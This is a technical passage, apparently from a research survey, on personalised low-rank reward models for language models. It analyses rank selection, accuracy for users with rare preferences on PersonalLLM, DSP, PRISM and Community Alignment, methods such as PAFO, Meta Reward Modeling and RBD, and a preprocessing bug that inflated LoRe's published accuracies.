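PRISM has about nine held-out comparisons for each of the 623 new users. Suppose the model has a 62% chance of predicting each choice correctly for every user, close to the variational model's 61.6% average accuracy. There is then an 80% chance that at least one user has no more than one correct prediction out of nine, an observed accuracy of 11% or lower, even though the model fits every user equally well.

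The same kind of bound as before requires about 2,300 held-out comparisons per user to estimate every user's accuracy at five ranks to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence overall. With nine comparisons per user, the margin is 80 points. The 20 new annotators in the Reddit data have about 1,100 held-out comparisons each on average, which gives a margin of about six points. Choosing the rank by the worst user's accuracy is therefore more realistic with a few prolific annotators than with a large public user base.

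A low quantile varies less from sample to sample, but it mainly reflects how few comparisons each person has. If all PRISM users had a true accuracy of 62%, the tenth percentile of observed accuracy would still be 44%, or four correct out of nine. This bias is similar at every rank, so it partly cancels when developers compare ranks. A quantile also ignores any group that makes up a smaller share of users than the quantile covers. With known axes, the error that only 5% of users exceed is 1.02 at rank 1, 0.04 at rank 2 and 0.06 at rank 3, so the rule selects rank 2 and leaves out the same user as the average did.

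Averaging over the worst 5% of users fixes the second problem. This average is 1.02, 0.24 and 0.06 at the three ranks, so developers using it would choose rank 3. To limit the effect of luck, they can use half of the held-out comparisons to identify the worst-fit users and the other half to measure accuracy for those users. In PRISM, the worst 5% would be about 31 people, with roughly 140 comparisons in total for the second step, which gives a standard error of about four points. The estimate is unbiased for the selected people, but with so little data, developers will also select many ordinary users by chance in the first step.

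If developers know each user's group, such as their language or country, they can pool comparisons within each group and choose the rank by held-out accuracy in the worst group. Fair PCA offers guarantees for this approach, but these assume known vectors and do not account for noise in held-out accuracy. Developers would also have to know in advance which groupings matter.

### Giving users different ranks

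All these rules choose one rank for everyone. But the third direction in the example is expensive only because the 99 users who don't need it also have to estimate a weight for it. Developers could store the singular directions in order of strength and let each user's head use only some of them. (This is harder with minimax subspaces, which are not nested.)

The rank could depend on how much data a user has given. By the break-even rule, a user would get the conciseness direction after two answers, formality after 12 and humour after 101. This protects people with little data from noisy weights, but it does not help the humour user at 50 answers.

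A second option is to keep all three directions for everyone but shrink the weight on the weak one. If the axes are known, multiplying the estimated humour weight by 1/3 minimises the average error, at 0.047. This is slightly lower than at rank 2, and the humour user's error falls from 1.04 to 0.49. PReF already penalises large weights, but a uniform penalty does not necessarily shrink weak directions more than strong ones.

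The choice can also depend on the user's own answers. Suppose the model keeps a humour weight only if its estimate exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, and otherwise sets it to zero. With 50 answers, the noise in the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.14, so the model almost never keeps a weight that is truly 0 or drops one that is truly 1. The average error is 0.04 and the humour user's error is 0.06, both at least as low as at any single rank. With ten answers, the standard deviation is 0.32, and the model would wrongly keep the weight for 11% of the other users and drop it for the humour user 6% of the time.

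These calculations apply to one simple example and are not guarantees for real reward models. They also require a humour direction that is already known or has been learned well. Tian and colleagues' fallback is a similar, proven method, but it needs far more answers than this threshold, which tests only a single weight.

### Stopping at a maximum residual

Finally, developers could set a maximum squared residual and add directions until every user is below it. If they know the reward vectors, the bound max b_u ≤ σ_{k+1}² guarantees that they can stop once σ_{k+1}² is below the maximum. With a maximum of 0.5, the 90, 9 and 1 population needs three directions. In large populations, however, the bound is far too loose. If a million users each have a squared residual of 0.01 along the same direction, σ_{k+1}² is 10,000. Checking each b_u directly avoids adding directions for such small residuals.

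Without known vectors, developers have to estimate b_u from each user's own fit, and noise inflates the estimate. In the 40-dimensional example at rank 2, if the first two directions are accurate, the squared distance from a user's own fit to the shared subspace averages 0.76 for a user with no residual and 1.76 for the humour user. Flagging users whose squared distance exceeds 1.22 would catch the humour user about 95% of the time and mistakenly flag about one of the other 99 users.

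Developers can therefore often detect that the shared model fits a user badly even when the population is too small to learn that user's direction. Asking this user more questions would help here, but raising the rank would not. With 500 answers, a model fitted to this user alone would have a squared error of 0.08.

Like the fallback, the test needs at least d answers from each user. With fewer answers, developers can still state a maximum residual, but they cannot use this test to check whether a particular user's residual is below it.

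## Experiments with simulated users who hold rare preferences

Researchers can observe real users' choices but not the rewards behind them, so they cannot easily tell whether the model fits a user badly or the user chooses inconsistently. In a simulation, researchers define each user's reward function themselves, so they can generate as many choices from it as they need and measure the model's error for each user.

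The simulated users in this section are also perfectly consistent. They always pick the response they score higher, so a perfect model could predict 100% of their choices. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that real people's consistency over repeated answers is probably no higher than 0.9, where 1 is perfect.

### How PersonalLLM and DSP construct users

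*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) collects 10,402 open-ended prompts and eight responses to each from language models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Ten existing reward models score every response. A simulated user is a list of ten non-negative weights that sum to one, and the user's score for a response is the weighted sum of the ten models' scores. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. When α is large, all users weight the ten models about equally, and when α is very small, each user puts almost all the weight on one model.

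These users disagree a lot. In a population of 1,000, more than half the users shared a favourite response for only about half of the prompts. When Zollo and colleagues instead gave a reward model descriptions of 500 different people, a majority shared a favourite for close to 90% of prompts. The simulated population also matched the distribution of Americans' answers to opinion surveys fairly well, but this does not show, and Zollo and colleagues do not claim, that any single simulated user resembles a real person.

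The second dataset is DSP (domain-specific preference). Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves A Reward*, asked ChatGPT to answer 13,000 instructions as an expert in each of four domains: academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art. They kept the original answer to each instruction as a fifth, "normal" style. A user in a domain prefers that domain's answer to all the others.

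In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested how well reward models serve users with rare preferences on both PersonalLLM and DSP. For PersonalLLM, they drew 100 users with α = 0.001 and gave each user 20 training and 20 test comparisons. Each comparison pairs the user's highest-scoring response to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. For DSP, they created 500 users, of whom 60% prefer the academic style, 25% prefer the business style, and 5% prefer each of the entertainment, literature and normal styles. Each comparison pairs the user's preferred style with a randomly chosen one of the other four.

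### These users fit a small set of shared directions

Every PersonalLLM user's reward is a weighted sum of the same ten reward models' scores. If those scores are the shared directions, the user's weights are the user head and every residual is zero. The weights also satisfy LoRe's constraint. A model with ten directions could therefore represent every user if its network can reproduce the ten scores. When such a model does badly on a user with rare preferences, the cause must be estimation error, the training objective or the network's features, rather than a preference outside the subspace.

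With fewer than ten directions, some users' rewards could have a residual. However, each comparison pairs the user's best response with the worst, and the reward gap between them is so large that a small residual rarely reverses the choice.

In DSP, even two directions are enough to predict every choice if the network recognises the five styles. Place the styles at equal distances around a circle, let the two directions score a response by its two coordinates, and point each user's head towards the preferred style. That style then gets the highest score. (LoRe would need more columns because of its constraint on the weights.)

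Setting α = 0.001 makes the PersonalLLM population even simpler. The largest of a user's ten weights averages more than 0.99, so nearly every user copies a single reward model. The 100 users therefore fall into about ten groups of about ten.

### Support rate

Zhao and colleagues calculate a PersonalLLM user's support rate by measuring how often the other 99 users would make the same choice in that user's own comparisons. The 15 users with the lowest support rates form the minority. In DSP, the support rate is the share of users who prefer the same style, and the minority consists of the three styles with a 5% share each.

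DSP's minority styles have few followers. But in PersonalLLM, each reward model has about the same number of followers, so a user has a low support rate mainly because the reward model they copy often disagrees with the other nine. Dong and colleagues found such a model when they used eight reward models as eight users: it agreed with the majority only 33% of the time.

A single reward model for everyone failed to predict this user's choices, but a separate model trained only on the user's own data succeeded, so the preference was learnable. A personalised model that shared data between users had the best average accuracy but was only partly successful for this user. The separate models had far more data than a real person would supply, so their results don't show what would be practical.

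### Accuracy for the minority and the majority

Li, Zhou and colleagues explain why a single model fits a minority badly in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024). Suppose 85% of users pick a response with probability 0.8, and the other 15% pick it with probability 0.2. The best single prediction is 0.71, which is off by 0.09 for the majority and 0.51 for the minority. The minority's error grows as the majority's share rises.

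Zhao and colleagues found that personalisation often did not solve this problem, even though it should. The table gives the percentage of test choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| VPL | 50.33 | 86.71 | 30.91 | 77.18 |
| GPO | 34.00 | 88.82 | 33.73 | 78.22 |
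| P-RLHF | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Regularisation | 71.33 | 90.06 | 69.13 | 78.98 |
| Reweighting | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

VPL (variational preference learning) compresses a user's earlier choices into a short vector and computes rewards from that vector and the response. GPO (group preference optimization) uses a transformer to predict a user's next choice from earlier ones. P-RLHF, from Li and colleagues, learns a vector for each user and places it in front of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues' version adds examples of responses the user liked. The last three methods in the table start from this version.

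We would expect accuracies below 50% from a model that has learned the majority's taste and applies it to everyone. In DSP, a model that ranked the academic style first, business second and the other three in any order would predict 25% of the minority's choices on average. The single model, VPL and GPO scored close to this, at 31% to 34%, so VPL and GPO seem to have made little use of the information they had about each user. For VPL, one possible reason is that its user vector stops carrying information when each user gives little feedback, a problem that *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* points out.

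Most of the improvement for the minority comes from P-RLHF, before any correction for rare preferences. P-RLHF beats the single model by 14 points on PersonalLLM and by 38 points on DSP. PAFO adds just under five more points on each.

The PersonalLLM minority has only 15 users and 300 test comparisons, so each of these accuracies has a standard error of two to three points. All the percentages match whole numbers of correct choices out of 300, which suggests they come from a single run. PAFO chose correctly 225 times and reweighting 220. On DSP, PAFO's majority accuracy is a negligible 0.04 points below the single model's.

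PAFO weakened the link between a user's accuracy and the popularity of their preferences but did not remove it, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that PAFO breaks the link. On PersonalLLM, accuracy under PAFO was 4.2 points lower for every ten-point drop in support rate, compared with 5.2 points under P-RLHF and 7.7 under the single model.

### Group specialists and distillation

PAFO (Pareto fairness optimization) aims to help the minority without harming the majority. It has three steps:

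1. Train a P-RLHF model on everyone's data. Since most of these data come from the majority, this model serves as the majority's specialist.
2. Continue training copies of it on the minority groups' data, to get a specialist for each group.
3. Start a final model from one of the minority specialists and train it on everyone's data. For each comparison, it learns to match both the user's actual choice and the probability that the specialist for that user's group gives to the choice.

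The third step is a form of distillation, in which one model is trained on the outputs of other models. The final model takes the user's identity and history as input, but not the group, so developers don't need group labels once training ends.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a DSP user who prefers the literary style compares a poem about job hunting with a researcher's numbered list. The P-RLHF model scored the poem 3.8 points below the list, which implies a 2% probability that this user would pick the poem. PAFO scored the poem 0.7 points above the list, which implies a 66% probability.

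The specialists also help explain why predictions are poor for the minority. On PersonalLLM, the minority specialist correctly predicted 86.67% of the minority's choices, 16 points more than the P-RLHF model it started from. It has the same architecture as that model and was trained further on the minority's comparisons, with no new data. The network can therefore represent these users' preferences much better than it does after ordinary training, so a large part of the error must come from the training objective. The specialist's accuracy on the majority fell to 74.47%.

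PAFO's final model recovers less than a third of the specialist's gain for the minority. Its task is harder because the specialist can treat every user as a member of the minority, while the final model has to infer this from the user's identity and history.

In this experiment, though, developers could avoid the problem, because every test user also appears in the training data and their group is already known. Sending minority users to their specialist and everyone else to the P-RLHF model would give an overall accuracy of 88.9%, slightly above PAFO's 88.65%. Compared with PAFO, accuracy would be 12 points higher for the minority and about two points lower for the majority. Distillation is more useful when developers want to store only one model, or when they don't know which group new users belong to.

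Outside a simulation, the groups are hard to define. To calculate the support rate, developers need to know what every other user thinks of the same pairs of responses, but real users mostly rate different pairs.

### How far simple reweighting goes

Reweighting is a much simpler correction that multiplies the loss on each minority comparison by a fixed number and leaves the rest of training unchanged. Relative to the single model, it achieves 91% of PAFO's gain for the minority on PersonalLLM and 96% on DSP. But both methods build on P-RLHF, and these percentages include P-RLHF's own gain. Relative to P-RLHF, reweighting achieves about 64% of PAFO's gain on both datasets.

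Its accuracy for majority users was two points lower than P-RLHF's on DSP but 0.8 points higher on PersonalLLM.

Zhao and colleagues tried only multipliers of 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and even 1.3 raises the minority's share of the total weight only from 15% to 19%. Among the multipliers that reduced unfairness, they chose the one with the best majority accuracy. The results therefore show that a slight change in the weights helps, but not how much a larger change could help the minority.

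### Low-rank models on the same kind of users

None of the methods in the table is a low-rank model with personal heads. The single model gives everyone the same reward, and the others feed information about the user into a network, which can combine that information with the response in ways that no weighted sum of k fixed functions could reproduce. Zhao and colleagues train their networks with low-rank adapters of rank 8, but all users share these adapters, so this rank is not the number of reward directions. Their results show that rare preferences can cause large errors even without a restriction on rank, but they don't show how these errors would change with k.

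Low-rank models have also been through tests on PersonalLLM with α = 0.001. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* gives these average accuracies:

| Model | Users in the training data | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| LoRe | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| PReF | 94.4 | 81.1 |
| Variational model | 95.6 | 95.1 |

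The single model reaches 90% accuracy even though users are as diverse as this dataset allows, so the ten reward models must agree on most of the comparisons. LoRe does no better than the single model. PReF's accuracy is 13 points lower for new users than for users in the training data. Both groups come from the same population and share the same directions, so the gap most likely comes from error in the heads estimated for new users.

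These averages do not show how well the models serve users with low support rates. To test the effect of rank, researchers could fit a low-rank model to PersonalLLM with different values of k and measure accuracy separately for the followers of each reward model. They could also repeat Barreto and colleagues' test with a held-out reward model and measure how far that reward model lies from the learned directions.

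### Learned starting weights and an emphasis on hard-to-fit users

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, applied reweighting to a low-rank model. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, represents each user's reward as a weighted sum of only two base reward functions. They tested it on real annotators instead of simulated users, so the true rewards are unknown, but they did measure accuracy for the worst-served users.

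The method learns shared starting weights from which a new user's head can be fitted quickly. During training, each user's head starts at these weights and takes one gradient step on a tenth of that user's comparisons. Training then adjusts the starting weights and the base functions to reduce the loss on the other nine-tenths. Training thus includes fitting a head from a few examples, which is the condition under which Barreto and colleagues' bound extends to new users.

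The second component, the robust personalisation objective, gives more weight to users who are still badly fitted after this step. If L is a user's loss, the training objective uses

σ((L − τ)/γ) · L,

where τ is a threshold that separates the hardest users in a batch from the rest, and γ controls how sharply the weight changes around it. Cai and colleagues set τ so that half the users in a batch count as hard, and set γ = 0.5. But their batches contain only two users. If the two losses differ by 0.2 and τ lies halfway between them, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. The harder user then counts about 1.2 times as much as the other, similar to the multipliers that Zhao and colleagues tried.

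Emphasizing the hardest users more strongly did not help them. In tests with batches of eight, treating only the hardest 10% as hard gave lower accuracy for the worst-served users than treating 20% or 50% as hard. Accuracy for these users was also lower when Cai and colleagues made γ very small. A likely reason is that the largest losses are often due to chance, which also affects minimax methods on noisy data.

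On PRISM, Meta Reward Modeling had an average accuracy of 65.3%, compared with 64.4% for a single model and 63.0% for LoRe. Removing its components one at a time, in a version with slightly lower accuracy, gave these results for new users:

| Version | Average | Worst 10% of users | Worst 20% | Worst 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 64.9 | 37.9 | 43.9 | 53.2 |
| Without the robust objective | 64.5 | 37.2 | 43.5 | 52.7 |
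| Without learned starting weights | 63.1 | 36.1 | 41.9 | 51.4 |

The robust objective raises accuracy by 0.7 points for the worst tenth of new users and by 0.4 points for the worst tenth of users in the training data. Both gains are smaller than the standard deviation across the 20 random data splits, about 0.8 to 1.3 points. Averaging over the splits removes some of this noise, so there may be a real but small benefit. The learned starting weights help more, but they raise average accuracy by about as much as accuracy for the worst tenth.

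The worst users' accuracies are below 50% for every method, but chance could produce almost the same figures. Suppose the model has a 65% chance of predicting each choice correctly for every user, and each user has nine test comparisons, as in the PRISM split from the previous section. The worst 10%, 20% and 50% of users would then have average accuracies of 37%, 42% and 53%. Cai and colleagues take the low accuracies as a sign that existing methods fail on unusual preferences, but the figures are also compatible with a model that serves everyone equally well.

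Results on the other dataset, the Reddit summaries, are less affected by chance because each of its 40 annotators has well over 1,000 test comparisons. The worst tenth is four people, whose accuracy is therefore known fairly precisely. Meta Reward Modeling was more accurate for these four than the other methods. But results without the robust objective are given only for PRISM, so we cannot tell whether that objective or the learned starting weights improved accuracy for these four people.

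The heads may also differ very little between users. Cai and colleagues fit each user's head with a single step of the Adam optimiser, using a learning rate of 0.001 on PRISM. Adam's first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so all users get almost the same reward unless the base functions produce very large scores. The small lead over the single model is consistent with this.

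Cai and colleagues also varied the number of base functions. With one, a head can only strengthen, weaken or reverse a common ranking of responses. Adding a second function raised accuracy slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. If one step hardly moves the heads, extra functions have little chance to help a user with unusual preferences, so this result is weak evidence that two are enough for such users.

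## Evidence from real users' preferences

Computing b_u for a real person, unlike a simulated one, requires estimating the whole reward vector. This vector has 4,096 entries in LoRe's embedding, and few people answer that many comparisons. The 40 Reddit annotators in Bose and colleagues' experiments come closest, averaging about 4,000 labelled pairs each.

Even a reward direction shared by hundreds of people is hard to recover as a vector. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 participants, each with at least 100 comparisons, into two halves and fitted one common reward direction to each half. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37 (1 would mean they were identical). Yet their scores for held-out pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and the direction from one half correctly predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, compared with 67.2% for that half's own direction. Presumably the two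 vectors differ mainly along directions in which the compared responses hardly vary, so the difference rarely changes the predicted choice.

If data from 470 people leave the vector this uncertain, one person's data cannot determine the length of that person's residual. Researchers can still test whether a reward fitted to one person predicts that person's held-out choices better than a reward fitted to everyone.

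### A common part and a personal part

Eldagla and colleagues designed a method for this test, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD). It splits each user head into a common part w̄ and a personal part δ_u:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V (w̄ + δ_u).

V w̄ is one reward direction for the whole population, and V δ_u is the user's departure from it. The researchers fit V, w̄ and every δ_u together by maximum likelihood, with separate penalties on the length of V w̄ and the lengths of the departures. After training, they set every δ_u to zero and measure held-out accuracy again. If the departures had captured something real about individuals, accuracy would fall.

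They used two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment. Both record which participant made each choice.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 from 75 countries | 15,000 from five countries |
| Users in the main analysis | 1,029 | 200 |
| Selection | No minimum number of comparisons | English, at least 50 comparisons |
| Median comparisons per user | 15 held out | 225 in total |
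| Held-out comparisons | 15,754 | 9,010 |

The rank sweep and the tests on new users cover only Community Alignment, which has far more data per person.

### What the personal terms add

The frozen reward model alone predicted 64.0% of held-out choices in Community Alignment. RBD predicted about 67% at every rank tested, from 1 to 20. LoRe nearly matched the frozen model at rank 1 but fell to about 61% at rank 5 and above. LoRe had memorised its training data, correctly predicting 99.5% of the training comparisons, compared with 72.5% for RBD.

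All of RBD's gain came from the population direction. The personal terms changed held-out accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 points across ranks and runs. A near-zero change is almost guaranteed at rank 1, because with a single column a personal term can change predicted choices only by reversing the common direction, which happened in 13 of 1,000 user fits. The evidence against useful personal terms therefore comes from ranks 5 to 20.

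The penalty on the personal terms does not explain the result, because Eldagla and colleagues varied its strength from 0 to 16 and found no benefit at any value. A shortage of data is not an obvious explanation either, because they found no benefit for the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250.

They then fitted the model on 140 users, froze V and w̄, and learned only δ_u for each of the other 60.

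| Comparisons from the new user | Population direction only | With a fitted personal term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Fitting a personal term for a new user never beat using the population direction. The shortfalls were small and similar in size to their standard deviations across three runs, so it is safer to read the table as showing no benefit than harm. The population direction beat the frozen model by 2.9 points on people whose data was not used to fit it.

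On PRISM, the researchers scored each user's held-out pairs with the direction fitted to that user, then with the direction fitted to another user chosen at random. The two directions were about equally accurate, as they were on Community Alignment.

### Could the method have found personal preferences?

A method may find nothing because it is insensitive, so Eldagla and colleagues tested RBD on 60 simulated users whose preferences they had set. Each user liked some of ten concepts and disliked others, and all judged the same pool of 1,200 responses. At least two users made opposite choices on 37% of the distinct pairs. In one run, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of held-out choices, while directions fitted to each user predicted 91%. Over four runs, a user's own direction outperformed another user's by an average of 40 points.

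This is also the simulation, mentioned earlier, in which LoRe needed two columns to match RBD with one (88.81% against 88.97%).

However, good predictions did not guarantee that the model had identified the user. Even in these favourable conditions, RBD matched only about half of the users to their own planted direction and assigned the rest to another user's.

Another control used PRISM's real embeddings. The researchers picked a direction, removed the existing preference along it from every embedding difference and inserted an artificial one, so that one group of users favoured the direction and the other opposed it. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the artificial signal to 0.83 with it. Users' own directions predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a global direction. PRISM therefore has enough data per person for RBD to recover a disagreement of this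 kind.

The artificial disagreement was very strong, though. Along the chosen direction, it was half the length of a typical embedding difference. In 4,096 dimensions, a randomly chosen direction normally captures about 1/64 of that length, so the inserted signal was roughly 32 times as large as the original one. The two groups also disagreed along the same line, which one shared direction can represent, so the inserted preference gave no user a residual. The control shows that RBD can identify which side of a strong disagreement between groups a user is on. It does not test whether RBD can detect a weak preference or one held by a single person, and Eldagla and colleagues acknowledge that their controls do not rule out weaker or differently encoded preferences.

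### Why the null result does not show that users agree

RBD can capture personal preferences only within the learned subspace, because V δ_u is a combination of V's columns. If V covers only conciseness and formality, the personal term cannot add a weight on humour. Setting δ_u to zero might then leave the model's accuracy for a user unchanged, even if a third of that user's choices depend on humour.

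The limitation is less serious for preferences that many people share. The researchers fitted V together with the personal terms, so a strong disagreement between large groups could have become one of V's 20 columns. The personal terms still added nothing, which is evidence against such disagreements, at least as linear directions in this embedding. It is little evidence about tastes that only one or two of the 200 users hold.

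The average could also hide a benefit inside the subspace for a few users. If two of the 200 users gained 20 points each, the average would rise by only 0.2 points, about one standard deviation of the measured effect.

A more direct test would give each user a small, heavily penalised correction outside the span of V and check whether it improves held-out predictions. The 941 participants with at least 100 comparisons are natural candidates. They have too few answers to estimate an unrestricted correction in 4,096 dimensions, so researchers would have to limit it, for example to a few dozen named features of a response. A null result would then apply only to those features.

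The population direction also depends on the dataset. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of held-out choices in Community Alignment, compared with 70.5% for the direction fitted to Community Alignment in the same experiment. It did worse than the frozen reward model, which predicted 63.6%. People in the two datasets may want different things, but they also judged different responses to different prompts, so the drop cannot be attributed to preferences alone.

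### LoRe's published accuracies

RBD's null result conflicts with the large gains Bose and colleagues published for LoRe. On PRISM, they reported 71.0% accuracy, compared with 62.5% for a single reward model. Accuracy was also 71.0% for new users, although they supplied an average of fewer than four comparisons each to fit the head.

Eldagla and colleagues found that the released preprocessing code stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected one as a Python list, which put brackets and quotation marks around the text. A model could therefore identify the rejected response by its punctuation, in both the training and held-out data. When they formatted both responses identically, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the frozen reward model.

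They also corrected the reference direction that LoRe's penalty uses. The code was supposed to load the reward model's scoring layer but took a column from an internal layer instead.

According to Eldagla and colleagues, private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicates that the preprocessing fault affected the published accuracies. The size of the effect is unclear, because the faulty code gave 98% when rerun, not the published 71%. Other groups' results also cast doubt on LoRe's reported lead over a single model. In the tests described in the previous section, LoRe scored slightly below a single model on both PRISM and PersonalLLM, whereas Bose and colleagues reported a lead of about seven points on the same type of PersonalLLM users.

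Their published lead on the Reddit summaries was smaller, at 66.5% against 63.7% with 150 comparisons from each training annotator. Eldagla and colleagues did not rerun that experiment.

### Other comparisons with a single model

*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) describes the evidence for personalisation as mixed. It cites gains reported by Bose and colleagues and by Shenfeld and colleagues, but also cites Rezk and colleagues (2025) as finding that non-personalised baselines often match or beat personalised methods, both in predicting choices and in the quality of the language model trained on the reward.

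*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a 720-user version of PRISM that other researchers had filtered to keep difficult and highly personal cases. The table gives accuracies for models built on the same 8-billion-parameter language model.

| Model | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|
| PAL | 56.74 |
| GPO | 57.29 |
| VPL | 58.25 |
| SynthesizeMe with a fine-tuned reward model | 62.84 |
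| Single fine-tuned reward model | 63.27 |
| P-GenRM | 65.32 |

PAL describes each user as a mixture of a few prototype users, so it is the closest of these methods to a shared low-rank model. It had the lowest accuracy. SynthesizeMe writes a short description of the user from their earlier choices and adds it to the prompt. The single model was trained on the unfiltered data, which may have given it an advantage over some of the others.

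P-GenRM, Zhang and colleagues' method, did beat the single model, by two points. It is a language model that reads three of the user's earlier choices, writes down what the user seems to want for the current prompt, turns this into weighted scoring criteria and then scores both responses. It can use any criterion it can put into words, so it isn't limited to a fixed set of k directions. The extra reasoning may account for part of the gain, but the user's own history clearly contributes too, since accuracy fell to 57.65% when Zhang and colleagues scored responses using only the preferences of eight similar users.

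RBD found no such advantage for a user's own data over another user's. The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the different results, including the filtered dataset and P-GenRM's training on users' own histories. People may differ in ways that depend on the prompt and that a fixed linear direction misses. If so, a linear model's null result would understate how much people differ.

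*Rethinking Personalized Generation* reports that a small ranking model with no user-specific parameters matches personalised reward models that fit such parameters from labelled comparisons. The ranking model takes a summary of the user's past interactions as input, so the result is not evidence against personalisation. It suggests that a developer who already has such a history may not need a separate head for each user.

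Kang offers a theoretical reason why results might differ between populations. In his model, people answer questions over time while the system improves its recommendations. If the users' heads together span every reward direction that could change which response is best, a simple greedy method has a bounded total loss, however long it runs. Otherwise, every method in a broad class has a total loss that keeps growing at least logarithmically. The theorem assumes exact sharing, so it does not cover users with a residual.

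### Accuracy across clusters of preferences

An average gain could come entirely from users with common preferences. To check this, Zhang and colleagues divided P-GenRM's results on PRISM into 50 clusters of similar preferences, with between 18 and 930 samples each. The macro accuracy, which counts every cluster equally, was 0.6521, almost the same as the ordinary average of 0.6532.

The single fine-tuned model did worse by this measure. Its 70-billion-parameter version had an ordinary average accuracy of 63.4% but a macro accuracy of 60.6%, so it lost 2.8 points when small clusters counted as much as large ones. P-GenRM lost 0.1 points. This is some evidence that personalisation helps people with less common preferences, as it did for the simulated minorities in the PAFO experiments.

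P-GenRM's accuracy varied much more across individual clusters than the two averages suggest, ranging from 58.1% to 75.1% with a standard deviation of four points. But accuracy on a cluster of the median size, 105 samples, has a standard error of about 4.6 points, so chance alone could produce a spread this large. The data are compatible with either equal accuracy for all clusters or moderate differences between them. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because one conversation turn can supply several comparisons (up to six if it has four rated responses).

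Cluster averages also hide differences between users. Suppose ten users contribute ten comparisons each to a cluster, and the model's accuracy is 67% for nine of them but 50%, no better than chance, for the tenth. The cluster's accuracy is then 65.3%, the same as the overall average. The tenth user might have a large residual or might choose inconsistently, and the cluster's accuracy would be the same in both cases.

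Zhang and colleagues made this more likely by clustering the preference descriptions that P-GenRM itself generates for each prompt. If the model fails to detect a user's taste, the description will omit it, and the user will be grouped with people who do not share it. One person's comparisons can also fall into several clusters. Macro accuracy therefore gives equal weight to each kind of preference the model detects, not to each individual.

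### When a personal model carries almost no information

In *Test-Time Personalization*, Zhang and He (2026) measured results for each user separately. A language model wrote several candidate texts in a user's style, and a reward model picked one. Zhang and He compared a global reward model trained on everyone's data with a separate model for each user, which corresponds to fitting each user alone.

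For each user they calculated the correlation ρ_u between the reward model's scores and a measure of true quality. If the system picks the best-scoring of M candidates, the expected quality is approximately

μ_u + ρ_u σ_u c √(ln M),

where μ_u and σ_u are the mean and spread of the candidates' quality for this user and c is a constant. When ρ_u is near zero, generating more candidates does not help. Zhang and He say that a user's model has collapsed if ρ_u is below 0.1.

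On a product-review task, the personal models had a slightly higher average correlation than the global model (0.43 against 0.40). But the correlation collapsed for a quarter of users under their personal models, and no user's correlation was that low under the global model. The personal models also selected worse reviews overall, despite their higher average correlation.

The sample had only 20 users, so a quarter is five people, and a 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 9% to 49%. These were also the users with the longest histories, and personal models for people with less data may well collapse more often.

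Collapse is not the same as having an unusual preference. In a similar task with news headlines, Zhang and He found that users with collapsed models had candidates of nearly equal quality, which gave the model little to learn from. They reduced the problem by predicting a mean m and a variance s² for each text's quality q, with the training loss

½ log s² + (q − m)²/(2s²).

A large predicted variance reduces the influence of texts whose quality the model cannot predict. With this change, no user's model collapsed in any of the five tasks. The original failures therefore came from how the models learned from limited data, and are not evidence of how far those users' preferences lie from a shared subspace.

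The measure of quality is also indirect. Zhang and He used ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a candidate shares with the text the user wrote, but a user might prefer a candidate with quite different wording. Asking other people to judge does not fully solve this. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) reports that trained annotators agree only moderately on how good a personalised response is, and that reward models trained on such ratings reach a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with them. The paper argues that the intended user should ideally judge the response.

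### Finding the worst-fit user in real data

Chance makes the worst-fit user hard to identify in Community Alignment too, although its 200 users have about 45 held-out comparisons each, several times as many as in PRISM. If the model's true accuracy were 67% for every user, about two users would still score below 50% by chance, and the lowest score would probably be around 47%. If the model were only guessing for one user, that user would have just a 50% chance of scoring below 50%. A developer who investigated everyone under 50% could therefore miss that user while investigating two whom the model fits well.

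More held-out comparisons would make the scores reliable. With 400 per user, the standard error falls from seven points to 2.4, and a user at 50% would stand out clearly from 199 users at 67%. But researchers still could not tell why a user's score was low. To separate a residual from inconsistent choices, they would have to ask the same people some of the same questions again. If a person gives the same answers both times and the model still predicts them badly, the cause cannot be inconsistency, but it could be a residual, a badly estimated head or a preference that the embedding does not encode.
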